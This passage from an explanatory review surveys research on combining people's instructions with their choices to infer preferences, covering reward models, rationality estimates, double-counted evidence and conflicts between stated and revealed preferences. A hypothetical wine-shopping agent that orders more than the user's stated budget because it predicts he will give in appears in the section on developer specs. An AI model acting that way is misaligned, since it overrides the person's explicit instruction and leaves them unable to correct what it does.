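Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, did this with a game about picking mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. A person picked the better of two mushrooms, said which mushroom had the better colour, the better shape and so on, and described which features had mattered. The reward model learned from both kinds of comparison:

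loss = (1 − w) × loss on whole mushrooms + w × loss on single features

The number w sets the balance, and 0.5 worked best.

The system also uses the description to make new training examples. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, the system assumes that the other four features didn't affect the choice. It then swaps those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the same winner. One answer can produce up to 15 extra comparisons, because there are 15 ways to swap one or more of the four features. A listener might assume the same thing, but the assumption can be wrong, because people also leave things out when they don't think of them, like the man who forgot to mention his suitcase. Peng and colleagues limited this risk by swapping only the values in the pair the person had seen.

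With simulated answers, the full method needed fewer mushrooms than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate preferences, especially when only a few features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, in which GPT-4 listed the features mentioned in real people's descriptions.

A study with 36 people gave similar results, but the researchers told participants which preferences to have and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore shows that people can report a rule they were taught, which is much easier than explaining their own tastes. The 12 people who described the important features didn't report significantly more frustration than the 12 who only picked mushrooms, but because the groups were so small, this is weak evidence that describing features takes little effort.

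### Showing the person what the system inferred

The system can also propose the explanation itself. The woman with the toast couldn't say what the first three drafts lacked, but she might recognise the answer if the chatbot suggested that she preferred understatement. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system that states what it inferred from each choice and lets the person edit that inference.

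First, a language model writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs. It groups the reasons into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth, humour and suspense for films. It then judges which of two films has more of each quality. Another program has already turned the text about each film into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a statistical fit finds the combination of those numbers that best matches each quality. Ten numbers then describe the difference between two films, so the system has to learn only ten weights for each person.

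This reduction matters because two options usually differ in thousands of ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would suggest a preference for names early in the alphabet. A standard choice model lacks this common sense, and the named qualities supply some of it.

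After each choice, the person sees three statements about qualities on which the two options differed a lot. In one version of the system, they keep or delete each statement. In the other, they can move it to a different category, for example from "like" to "love" or "indifferent". The system averages these answers into a provisional weight for each quality. If θ is the list of weights it is trying to find and θ̄ is the list of provisional weights, it minimises:

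misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the weights predict the person's choices well. The second keeps the weights small unless the choices support larger ones. The third pulls the weights towards what the person said, and μ sets how strongly. The first term grows with each new choice while the third doesn't, so the person's words have the most influence when there are few choices.

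In the experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers tested how well the system could predict each choice from their other choices. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each figure comes from a separate group of about 150 people.

| Change to the system | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named qualities instead of ten random combinations of the numbers | +8.1 | +6.8 |
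| Named qualities plus statements that people kept or deleted | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Named qualities plus statements that people could move to another category | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row compares the named qualities with a weak alternative. The researchers also tried the ten combinations of numbers that capture the most variation between options. The named qualities predicted choices better than these combinations did for the dilemmas and about equally well for films. Making the model readable therefore didn't reduce its accuracy, but the gains of seven or eight points overstate how much the names themselves helped.

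People's edits improved predictions in three of the four tests. The 0.7-point drop for films could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit in that test. The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and by the end of the session the versions with and without them performed almost equally well.

In all four tests, people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their edits, even in the test where the edits didn't improve predictions. People are likely to agree with a summary that reflects their own answers, and people in Wu's experiment praised chatbot answers that they had rejected. Approval is therefore a poor test of a summary's accuracy, and a better test is how well the summary predicts choices that the system hasn't seen.

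The best value of μ also differed between subjects. The researchers chose the values for these results afterwards, using data from other participants. The value used during the dilemma experiment had given too much weight to people's statements. A developer using the method in a new field needs a small trial to find out how much weight to give what people say.

### A language model that reads both

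A language model can interpret a sentence without anyone first listing what else the person might have said. It can also represent the person's wants entirely in words. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, do this with CLIPR, a system that writes a short list of rules about the user.

CLIPR starts with sample requests and possible actions, such as a request for a drink and a choice of water, iced tea or hot coffee, but no record of which action the user would prefer. A language model identifies qualities on which the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and generates questions about any that the conversation hasn't yet settled. It then turns the answers into numbered rules.

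This step can lose some detail. In one conversation, the user asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the resulting rule was to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. The user can at least read the rule and notice the difference.

Choices enter once the system begins to act. The user accepts each action or names the one they wanted, which amounts to pointing at a better candidate. CLIPR considers asking another question when its accuracy in the latest batch of decisions falls unusually far below its past average:

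average accuracy − latest accuracy > α × standard deviation of past accuracy

The researchers usually set α to 1.5. After the user answers, the language model may use the answer to propose new rules, but CLIPR adopts them only if they would have done at least as well on the user's past choices. In a test where simulated users gave deliberately misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes.

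With other simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83 per cent of the time in a kitchen task, 48 per cent in a tidying task and 67 per cent in an object-fetching task. A language model given no information about the user scored 50, 28 and 31 per cent. In the kitchen task, a model given examples with the correct answers did almost as well as CLIPR, which had learned from conversation.

Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested CLIPR with 30 people on kitchen decisions. On 14 decisions similar to the training examples, it was right 84.0 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues' open-question method, which leaves the answers in the conversation instead of turning them into rules, scored 69.5 per cent, and a method that learns from users' edits scored 61.4 per cent. On 41 less familiar decisions, CLIPR scored 87.3 per cent and open questions 85.3 per cent, which isn't a reliable difference.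 CLIPR could also ask for clarification after mistakes, so its advantage on the familiar decisions may not come from the written rules.

CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same, that the sample requests cover the qualities that matter, and that the user responds to every decision. Its check on new rules can also miss errors. For example, if no past decision involved nuts, a rule about nuts will pass even if the language model misunderstood it.

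Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, give words a smaller role. Their system, CUPID, helps someone choose among dozens of language models. In each round, the user sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They can also add a short remark, such as "I need a cheap model".

CUPID keeps a running belief about which objectives matter to the user and an estimate of how well each model serves each objective. It updates both from the user's picks. A separate language model reads the remark and marks each candidate as fitting it or not. CUPID then decides which models to show next by giving each a score:

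score = expected value + bonus for uncertainty + bonus for fitting the remark − penalty for cost

CUPID can also penalize models that the user has seen often in recent rounds. The uncertainty bonus leads it to try models it has little data on. The bonus for fitting the remark has a limit that depends on how widely the other scores are spread. A remark can therefore move a model up the ranking, but it can't easily outweigh a clear preference in the user's picks.

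Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID on 25 models with four types of simulated user, and ran each test five times. Both the full system and a version without remarks found a suitable model every time. Remarks cut the average number of rounds from 4.2 to 2.2 for the first type of user, from 1.6 to 1 for the second and from 3.4 to 2.4 for the fourth. They didn't always save money, because for the third type they raised the average cost from 2 to 7 cents while the average number of rounds stayed at 2.

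The language model that played the simulated users could see the objectives and the properties of every candidate, so real people's remarks would be less well informed. In a separate test with hostile, repetitive or meaningless remarks, CUPID's final choices still scored about 79 out of 100, compared with 59 for a method based on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous models.

In a study with 51 people, CUPID reduced costs compared with the LMArena method, and people rated the models it found as about equally good or better. The study didn't test CUPID without remarks, so we can't tell how much the remarks contributed.

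Whether CLIPR or CUPID suits a remark better depends on how firmly the person means it. CLIPR can turn "no nuts, no exceptions" into a rule that applies to every later decision, while CUPID would only raise the scores of some candidates. CUPID's approach is better for a passing thought such as "maybe something cheaper", which would do harm as a permanent rule.

### Deciding what to ask next

A system that understands several channels also has to decide which one to use. Jeon and colleagues suggest estimating how much each type of question would reduce the system's uncertainty, while allowing for the effort it takes to answer. One simple measure is the expected bits of information per second of the person's time.

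Suppose a one-sentence description takes 30 seconds and is expected to provide 3 bits of information, while picking one of two pictures takes 5 seconds and is expected to provide 0.4 bits. The system should ask for the description first, because it provides 0.1 bits per second and the choice between pictures only 0.08. A second description would mostly repeat the first. If it adds only 0.6 bits, or 0.02 bits per second, the system should show pictures next.

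Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that compared demonstrations with choices between two options. Demonstrations were the best feedback at first, when the system had little information, and choices were better later for working out the details.

To calculate how much information a question is expected to provide, the system has to consider every answer the person might give. This is easy when there are two possible answers and very hard when the person can type anything. OPEN, which Handa and colleagues built for their study of news articles, therefore uses a language model to handle the wording and a Bayesian model to choose the questions.

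The language model first lists ten features of articles and ranks them by how much readers are likely to care. The Bayesian model starts with a large sample of imaginary readers, each with their own weights for the ten features. The weights vary most for the top-ranked features.

With two features per option, there are 45 options and 990 pairs. OPEN looks for a pair on which the imaginary readers disagree, although each has a clear preference. The language model turns that pair into an ordinary question. After the real reader answers, OPEN gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would have answered the same way and draws a new sample based on them.

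Pairs chosen in this way led to better predictions than pairs that the language model made up itself. People did significantly worse when they saw each option's features as a list of ones and zeros that they had to interpret, instead of in words, and one described being "thoroughly confused". OPEN's main limitation is that its questions can only cover its ten features. If a reader mainly wants articles by a particular journalist and the language model didn't list that as a feature, OPEN won't find this out, however many well-chosen pairs it shows.

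### How much each channel can reveal in the long run

Types of feedback differ in how much they could eventually reveal about a person's preferences, which is a separate issue from choosing the best next question. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out more possible preferences than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

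The proof treats every kind of feedback as a set of comparisons. A demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point, but not which of two bad paths is worse. A correction compares only paths with the same starting point, and an emergency stop compares a path only with a version of itself that ends early. Someone making comparisons can judge any two paths, so with enough time they can convey everything the other kinds of feedback can.

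The propositions assume that the value of a path is a weighted sum of known features and that the person never makes a mistake. They also assume that at least one comparison gives the system information that the other channel can't. That last assumption is usually reasonable, but the strict advantage of comparisons comes partly from it. The propositions don't cover instructions in natural language, so they don't show that pointing eventually conveys more than words.

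The ranking changes when feedback is limited. With five pieces of each kind of feedback on one simulated map, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops the most. A comparison adds only one constraint, while a demonstration adds one for each alternative the person could have chosen instead.

Which questions a system asks can matter more than the type of feedback it receives. In simulated worlds with pools of lava, emergency stops taught the system more than randomly chosen comparisons did. The simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

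Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some preferences undetermined. If every path through a room crosses the same amount of rug, the robot needs feedback from a different room to learn whether the rug matters.

Their teaching program therefore first picks the most informative environments, then the feedback to give in each. On maps the learner hadn't seen, this led to much better behaviour than spreading the same amount of feedback at random. The program starts with the correct preferences, so a system that is still learning them can't use it directly. Such a system can still vary the situations it asks about, especially when more questions about familiar ones no longer change its predictions.

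## What goes wrong when words and choices are combined?

Suppose the café owner types "hand-drawn, please" before she has seen any logos. For simplicity, the system considers only two hypotheses, that she wants a hand-drawn logo or that she wants muted colours. It treats her request as favouring "hand-drawn" by 9 to 1. It then shows her three pairs, each pairing a bright hand-drawn logo with a muted computer-drawn one, and she picks the muted logo every time.

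With β at 2, someone who wants muted colours makes that pick 88 per cent of the time, and someone who wants a hand-drawn logo makes it 12 per cent of the time. Each pick therefore multiplies the odds in favour of muted colours by e², or about 7.4:

odds of muted colours against hand-drawn = (1/9) × 7.4 × 7.4 × 7.4 ≈ 45

The system now puts the probability that she wants muted colours close to 1, whatever she typed. That may be right, but the conclusion depends heavily on how reliable her picks are and how many separate pieces of evidence they amount to, neither of which the system can observe directly.

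| What the system assumes about the three picks | Belief that she wants a hand-drawn logo |
|---|---|
| They tell it nothing | 90% |
| They are independent, and β is 2 | 2% |
| They share one cause and count as a single pick, and β is 2 | 55% |
| They are independent, and β is 0.5 | 67% |

### Misjudged reliability

Researchers often use the same β for every kind of feedback, and many set it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared this with estimating β from data. They estimated it from 20 pieces of feedback given by a simulated person with known goals in worlds made of coloured squares. The system then had to learn an unknown goal from five new pieces. When the person made many mistakes, a system using the estimated β did much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as one given the true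 value.

Guessing β too high did more harm than guessing it too low. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person picks something worse than the best option, the model gives that pick a probability of at most exp(−β × loss) under the person's real preferences, where the loss is the difference in value. If the café owner clicks by mistake on a logo worth 1 less to her than the other, the model gives this a 12 per cent chance at a β of 2 and a 0.7 per cent chance at a β of 5. With a β of 5, the system nearly rules out what she really wants after a single slip. A β that is too low only makes the system slow to reach a conclusion.

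They therefore advise guessing low when in doubt. This works for a system with one kind of feedback, but it doesn't settle how to weigh clicks against words, because underrating her clicks means overrating her sentence. If β is really 2 and the system uses 0.5, it will still favour the hand-drawn logo at 67 per cent, when that figure should have dropped to 2 per cent.

A wrong β also leads a system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were the best feedback to start with, but Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative when people made many mistakes, even if they were equally unreliable at both. A careless person who can demonstrate anything will often do something uninformative, while a comparison limits them to two options that the system chose because they were informative.

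The researchers also tested their method with seven people, using slippery controls that made it hard to demonstrate a path. Estimating β helped with the demonstrations, especially when the system could decide what to ask for. It made little difference to comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The group was very small, but the result fits the simulations. In further simulations, an estimated β partly made up for some consistent errors, such as short-sightedness, but not for over-optimism.

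Calibration is the hard part in practice. Ghosal and colleagues could tell people which squares to value, but nobody can assign the café owner a taste in logos. A system could show her some pairs twice and see how often she changes her mind. That would catch carelessness, but not a habit she follows consistently.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying probabilities assumes that each signal is separate evidence. Suppose the muted logo was on the right in all three pairs, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner clicks on the right-hand logo whatever it looks like. Then:

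P(three muted picks | wants hand-drawn) = 0.9 × 0.12³ + 0.1 ≈ 0.10

P(three muted picks | wants muted colours) = 0.9 × 0.88³ + 0.1 ≈ 0.71

Together the picks now favour muted colours by about 7 to 1, whereas independent picks would favour them by about 400 to 1. The hand-drawn logo stays ahead at 56 per cent. A one-in-ten suspicion therefore makes three picks about as informative as one. More pairs with the same layout won't help, because the ratio never gets much above 7. Putting the muted logo on the left just once would help a great deal. If she still picked it, the suspicion would be gone and the ratio would return to 400 to 1.

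Words and clicks can also give the same information. People in Ellis and Huang's study wrote their prompts with their choices in view, so the prompts were partly summaries of those choices. If the café owner says "muted colours, I suppose" after three clicks, she may only be describing what she noticed herself clicking on. A system that multiplies the two together as independent evidence would then count the clicks twice.

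The same thing can happen on a larger scale. If a developer trained one reward model on the guidance that labellers had read and another on the choices they made with it in mind, adding the two scores would unintentionally give the guidance double weight. Recording what people had read or seen before they gave each signal would at least reveal the overlap.

### Assuming the wrong alternatives

The system may also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

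To measure how much such mistakes matter, the researchers simulated people demonstrating paths across a grid with patches of lava. The robot made various mistakes about which paths the person could have shown it. The table gives the average *regret*, which here means how much lower the robot scored than one that knew the person's real options.

| The robot's mistake | Could the person have chosen the best path? | Average regret |
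|---|---|---|
| Left out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | 0.00 |
| Added options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Did both | No | 2.06 |

Many of these mistakes were harmless. The median regret was zero for every type, and a few severe mistakes produced the high average of 2.06. In one example, the person could choose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the worse path but assumed that shorter, safer ones were available. Of the paths it considered, the person had picked the longest one with the most lava, so it concluded that they wanted to spend time in lava.

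Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst mistake less likely. They tested only simulated demonstrations, mostly with randomly drawn options. Pointing should be less prone to the problem because the system knows which candidates it displayed, although a person who sees a page of forty logos may look at only six.

Instructions are more vulnerable to wrong assumptions about what people would say. The 9 to 1 in the café owner's case might come from assuming that 90 per cent of people who want a hand-drawn logo ask for one, and only 10 per cent of people who want muted colours say "hand-drawn" instead. But she may have no word for the colours she likes, and "hand-drawn" may be the closest she can get. If half the people who want muted colours would say the same, her sentence favours a hand-drawn logo by only 1.8 to 1. The advice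 to assume more options is risky here, because her silence about colour seemed meaningful only after "muted colours" was added to the list of things she could have said.

A language model given both words and choices still has to infer what a person left unsaid, and its assumptions are harder to inspect than a list of alternatives.

### What more data can't settle

Even with the right β and alternatives, several preferences may fit unlimited feedback equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which preferences each kind of feedback can never distinguish. They prove that two kinds of feedback reveal more together than either does alone if each can distinguish some preferences that the other can't.

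Most of the kinds of feedback they studied leave similar questions open when all the feedback comes from one environment, so adding more kinds may help less than one would hope. Their analysis covers demonstrations, scores and comparisons, but not sentences, which may do better. The owner's clicks couldn't show whether she liked the muted colours or the thin lines that always came with them, but she can settle this by saying that she doesn't care about the lines.

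Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons reveal more when people make mistakes. If someone never errs, their picks show only which option they prefer. If they follow the usual choice model, they make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the options in a pair they get right 88 per cent of the time must differ more in value than those in a pair they get right 60 per cent of the time. This result assumes that the system sees every pair many times and that mistakes follow the formula exactly, which is why it doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum's proof that comparisons can't show which of two models people value more overall. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other patterns of mistakes wouldn't reveal the size of a preference.

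The remaining uncertainty often does no harm in the environment where the system learned, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. Suppose a robot watches people decide whether to press a button that opens one of two doors at random. Pressing the button is worth 5 on average whether the doors are worth 10 and 0 to them or 5 each, so people act the same way in both cases. In another building, the button always opens the second door. Pressing it is now worth either 0 or 5, and the robot can't tell which from what it has seen. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences learned in this way can be wrong by any amount in any environment that works differently, at least if people care where an action leads and not just about the action itself.

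Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when the assumptions about people are also wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later addressed this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also suggested gathering feedback in several environments, as Larian and colleagues' teaching program does.

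### When people say one thing and pick another

Sometimes the two signals conflict even though the system has read both correctly. For example, a man might tell his shopping agent to spend no more than €50 a month on wine, even though he has spent about €80 a month for the past year.

Ellis and Huang studied how AI agents handle conflicts between a person's prompt and their choices. An agent given only the prompt and an agent given only the choices predicted different lotteries in 25 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 per cent with GPT-5.4. When the predictions differed, an agent given both had to choose between them. Claude chose the prompt-based prediction 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it 49 per cent of the time.

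Ellis and Huang connect this to training. Anthropic trains its models on written principles, which they think gives more weight to a user's stated goals, while OpenAI uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their explanation is a conjecture, since the two models differ in many other ways and the study didn't vary how either was trained.

Siding with the prompt wasn't the better policy here, but it wasn't much worse. There were only two lotteries to choose from, so whenever the predictions differed, one of them was right. With Claude, the agent that had the choices was about three points more accurate overall, which implies that it was right in roughly 56 per cent of the disagreements:

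(56% − 44%) × 25% = 3 percentage points

These disagreements about lotteries were mostly between two imperfect predictions, and nobody involved was struggling to keep a resolution. The man with the wine budget may be struggling to keep one. If so, accuracy is the wrong test, because an agent that ordered €80 worth of wine might perfectly predict what he would have bought and still be doing what he asked it not to do.

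The main argument for following the instruction is that people use instructions to express goals they endorse, including goals they often fail to meet. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a learner who keeps asking for direct answers despite having said that they want to learn. A system that learns from such behaviour will make it easier for the learner to give up. An instruction also makes the system easier to hold to account, because anyone can check whether it kept to €50, whereas the man can hardly dispute an inference he has never seen.

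The argument is weaker when the instruction doesn't express a real goal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the economists' distinction to language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and intentions, but also what is socially desirable. The man may have typed €50 because it sounded sensible, or because he doesn't know what he spends. People can also describe their tastes badly, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared stated priorities with ratings. If the café owner asks for a hand-drawn logo and then rejects every one she sees, her clicks are probably the better guide, because she made them while looking at actual logos.

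A person's choice should count for more when their instruction was a guess about what they would like, and less when it was a decision about how they want to act. The same words can express a guess or a decision, and often only the person knows which they meant.

### When to ask

The agent could just ask the man whether he wants to keep to €50 this month. Questions cost time, so a simple rule is to ask when:

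chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong guess about the logo wastes ten minutes of the café owner's time and a question takes her 20 seconds. If the system gives "hand-drawn" a 55 per cent chance and goes ahead with a hand-drawn logo, the expected waste is four and a half minutes, so it should ask. If it gives "hand-drawn" a 2 per cent chance and draws a muted logo instead, the expected waste is about 12 seconds, so it shouldn't ask. But the 2 per cent figure assumes that her three picks are independent and reliable. If that assumption is wrong, the system will be too confident to ask and will miss the chance to discover its mistake.

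The wording of the question matters too. "You seem to prefer muted colours, is that right?" invites agreement, and the people in Wu's experiment readily defended answers they hadn't chosen. It would be safer to tell her that she asked for a hand-drawn logo but has picked three that weren't hand-drawn, and ask whether the next one should follow her request or her choices.

### What developers prescribe

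In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value, but that it also wants its models to understand intentions the instructions don't spell out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should use such context without letting it override the details of a request, and should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

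The Spec also limits how far a model may act on its own predictions. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat a decision it expects the user to make as one they have already made. In the wine example, the agent could mention that €50 is less than the man usually spends, but it could not order €80 worth on the grounds that he will probably give in.

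This is a reasonable default, partly because a person can correct an instruction more easily than an inference. It helps less when the instruction is a poor description of what someone likes. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in hard cases. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character more and so presumably leaves more of these conflicts to the model's judgement.

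Written rules are an uncertain guide to what a model will do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published in March, had already defended ranking instructions in a "chain of command", yet GPT-5.4 sided with people's prompts only about half the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the revised Spec.

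A stored preference can also conflict with a new request, as when someone who usually wants a chatty style asks for a letter to a court. The test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has a model decide whether to ignore a remembered preference, keep part of it while doing the task, or let it determine the whole response. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) sets up similar conflicts for rewriting text. Both tests allow for a preference that is real but irrelevant to the task, as with the court letter, in which case neither signal is wrong.

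### Preferences that change between the two signals

The formula for combining signals calculates how likely all of them are given one set of wants. If the café owner wanted a hand-drawn logo in January and muted colours in June, no single set of wants explains both signals well, so the system may settle on a compromise that she never wanted.

In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work on AI and education. Much of the useful material then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, which the tool left out for months. He noticed only after colleagues kept sending him papers that it should have found. His choices couldn't correct the outdated instruction because the tool never showed him a preprint that he could pick over a journal article. A system that uses instructions to filter candidates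 could avoid this by occasionally showing one that the instruction excludes, with an explanation.

A system can also give old evidence less weight. If it takes the square root of the odds every six months, a sentence that once favoured a hand-drawn logo by 9 to 1 favours it by 3 to 1 after six months and by 1.7 to 1 after a year. This suits passing tastes, but it would be dangerous for the mother who wants no recipes with nuts, since her child's allergy doesn't depend on how recently she mentioned it. Age alone is also weak evidence that a preference has changed, since most people in Kirk and colleagues' study still agreed with their own descriptions after two years. If dropping a rule could cause serious harm, the system should keep following it and ask from time to time whether it still applies.
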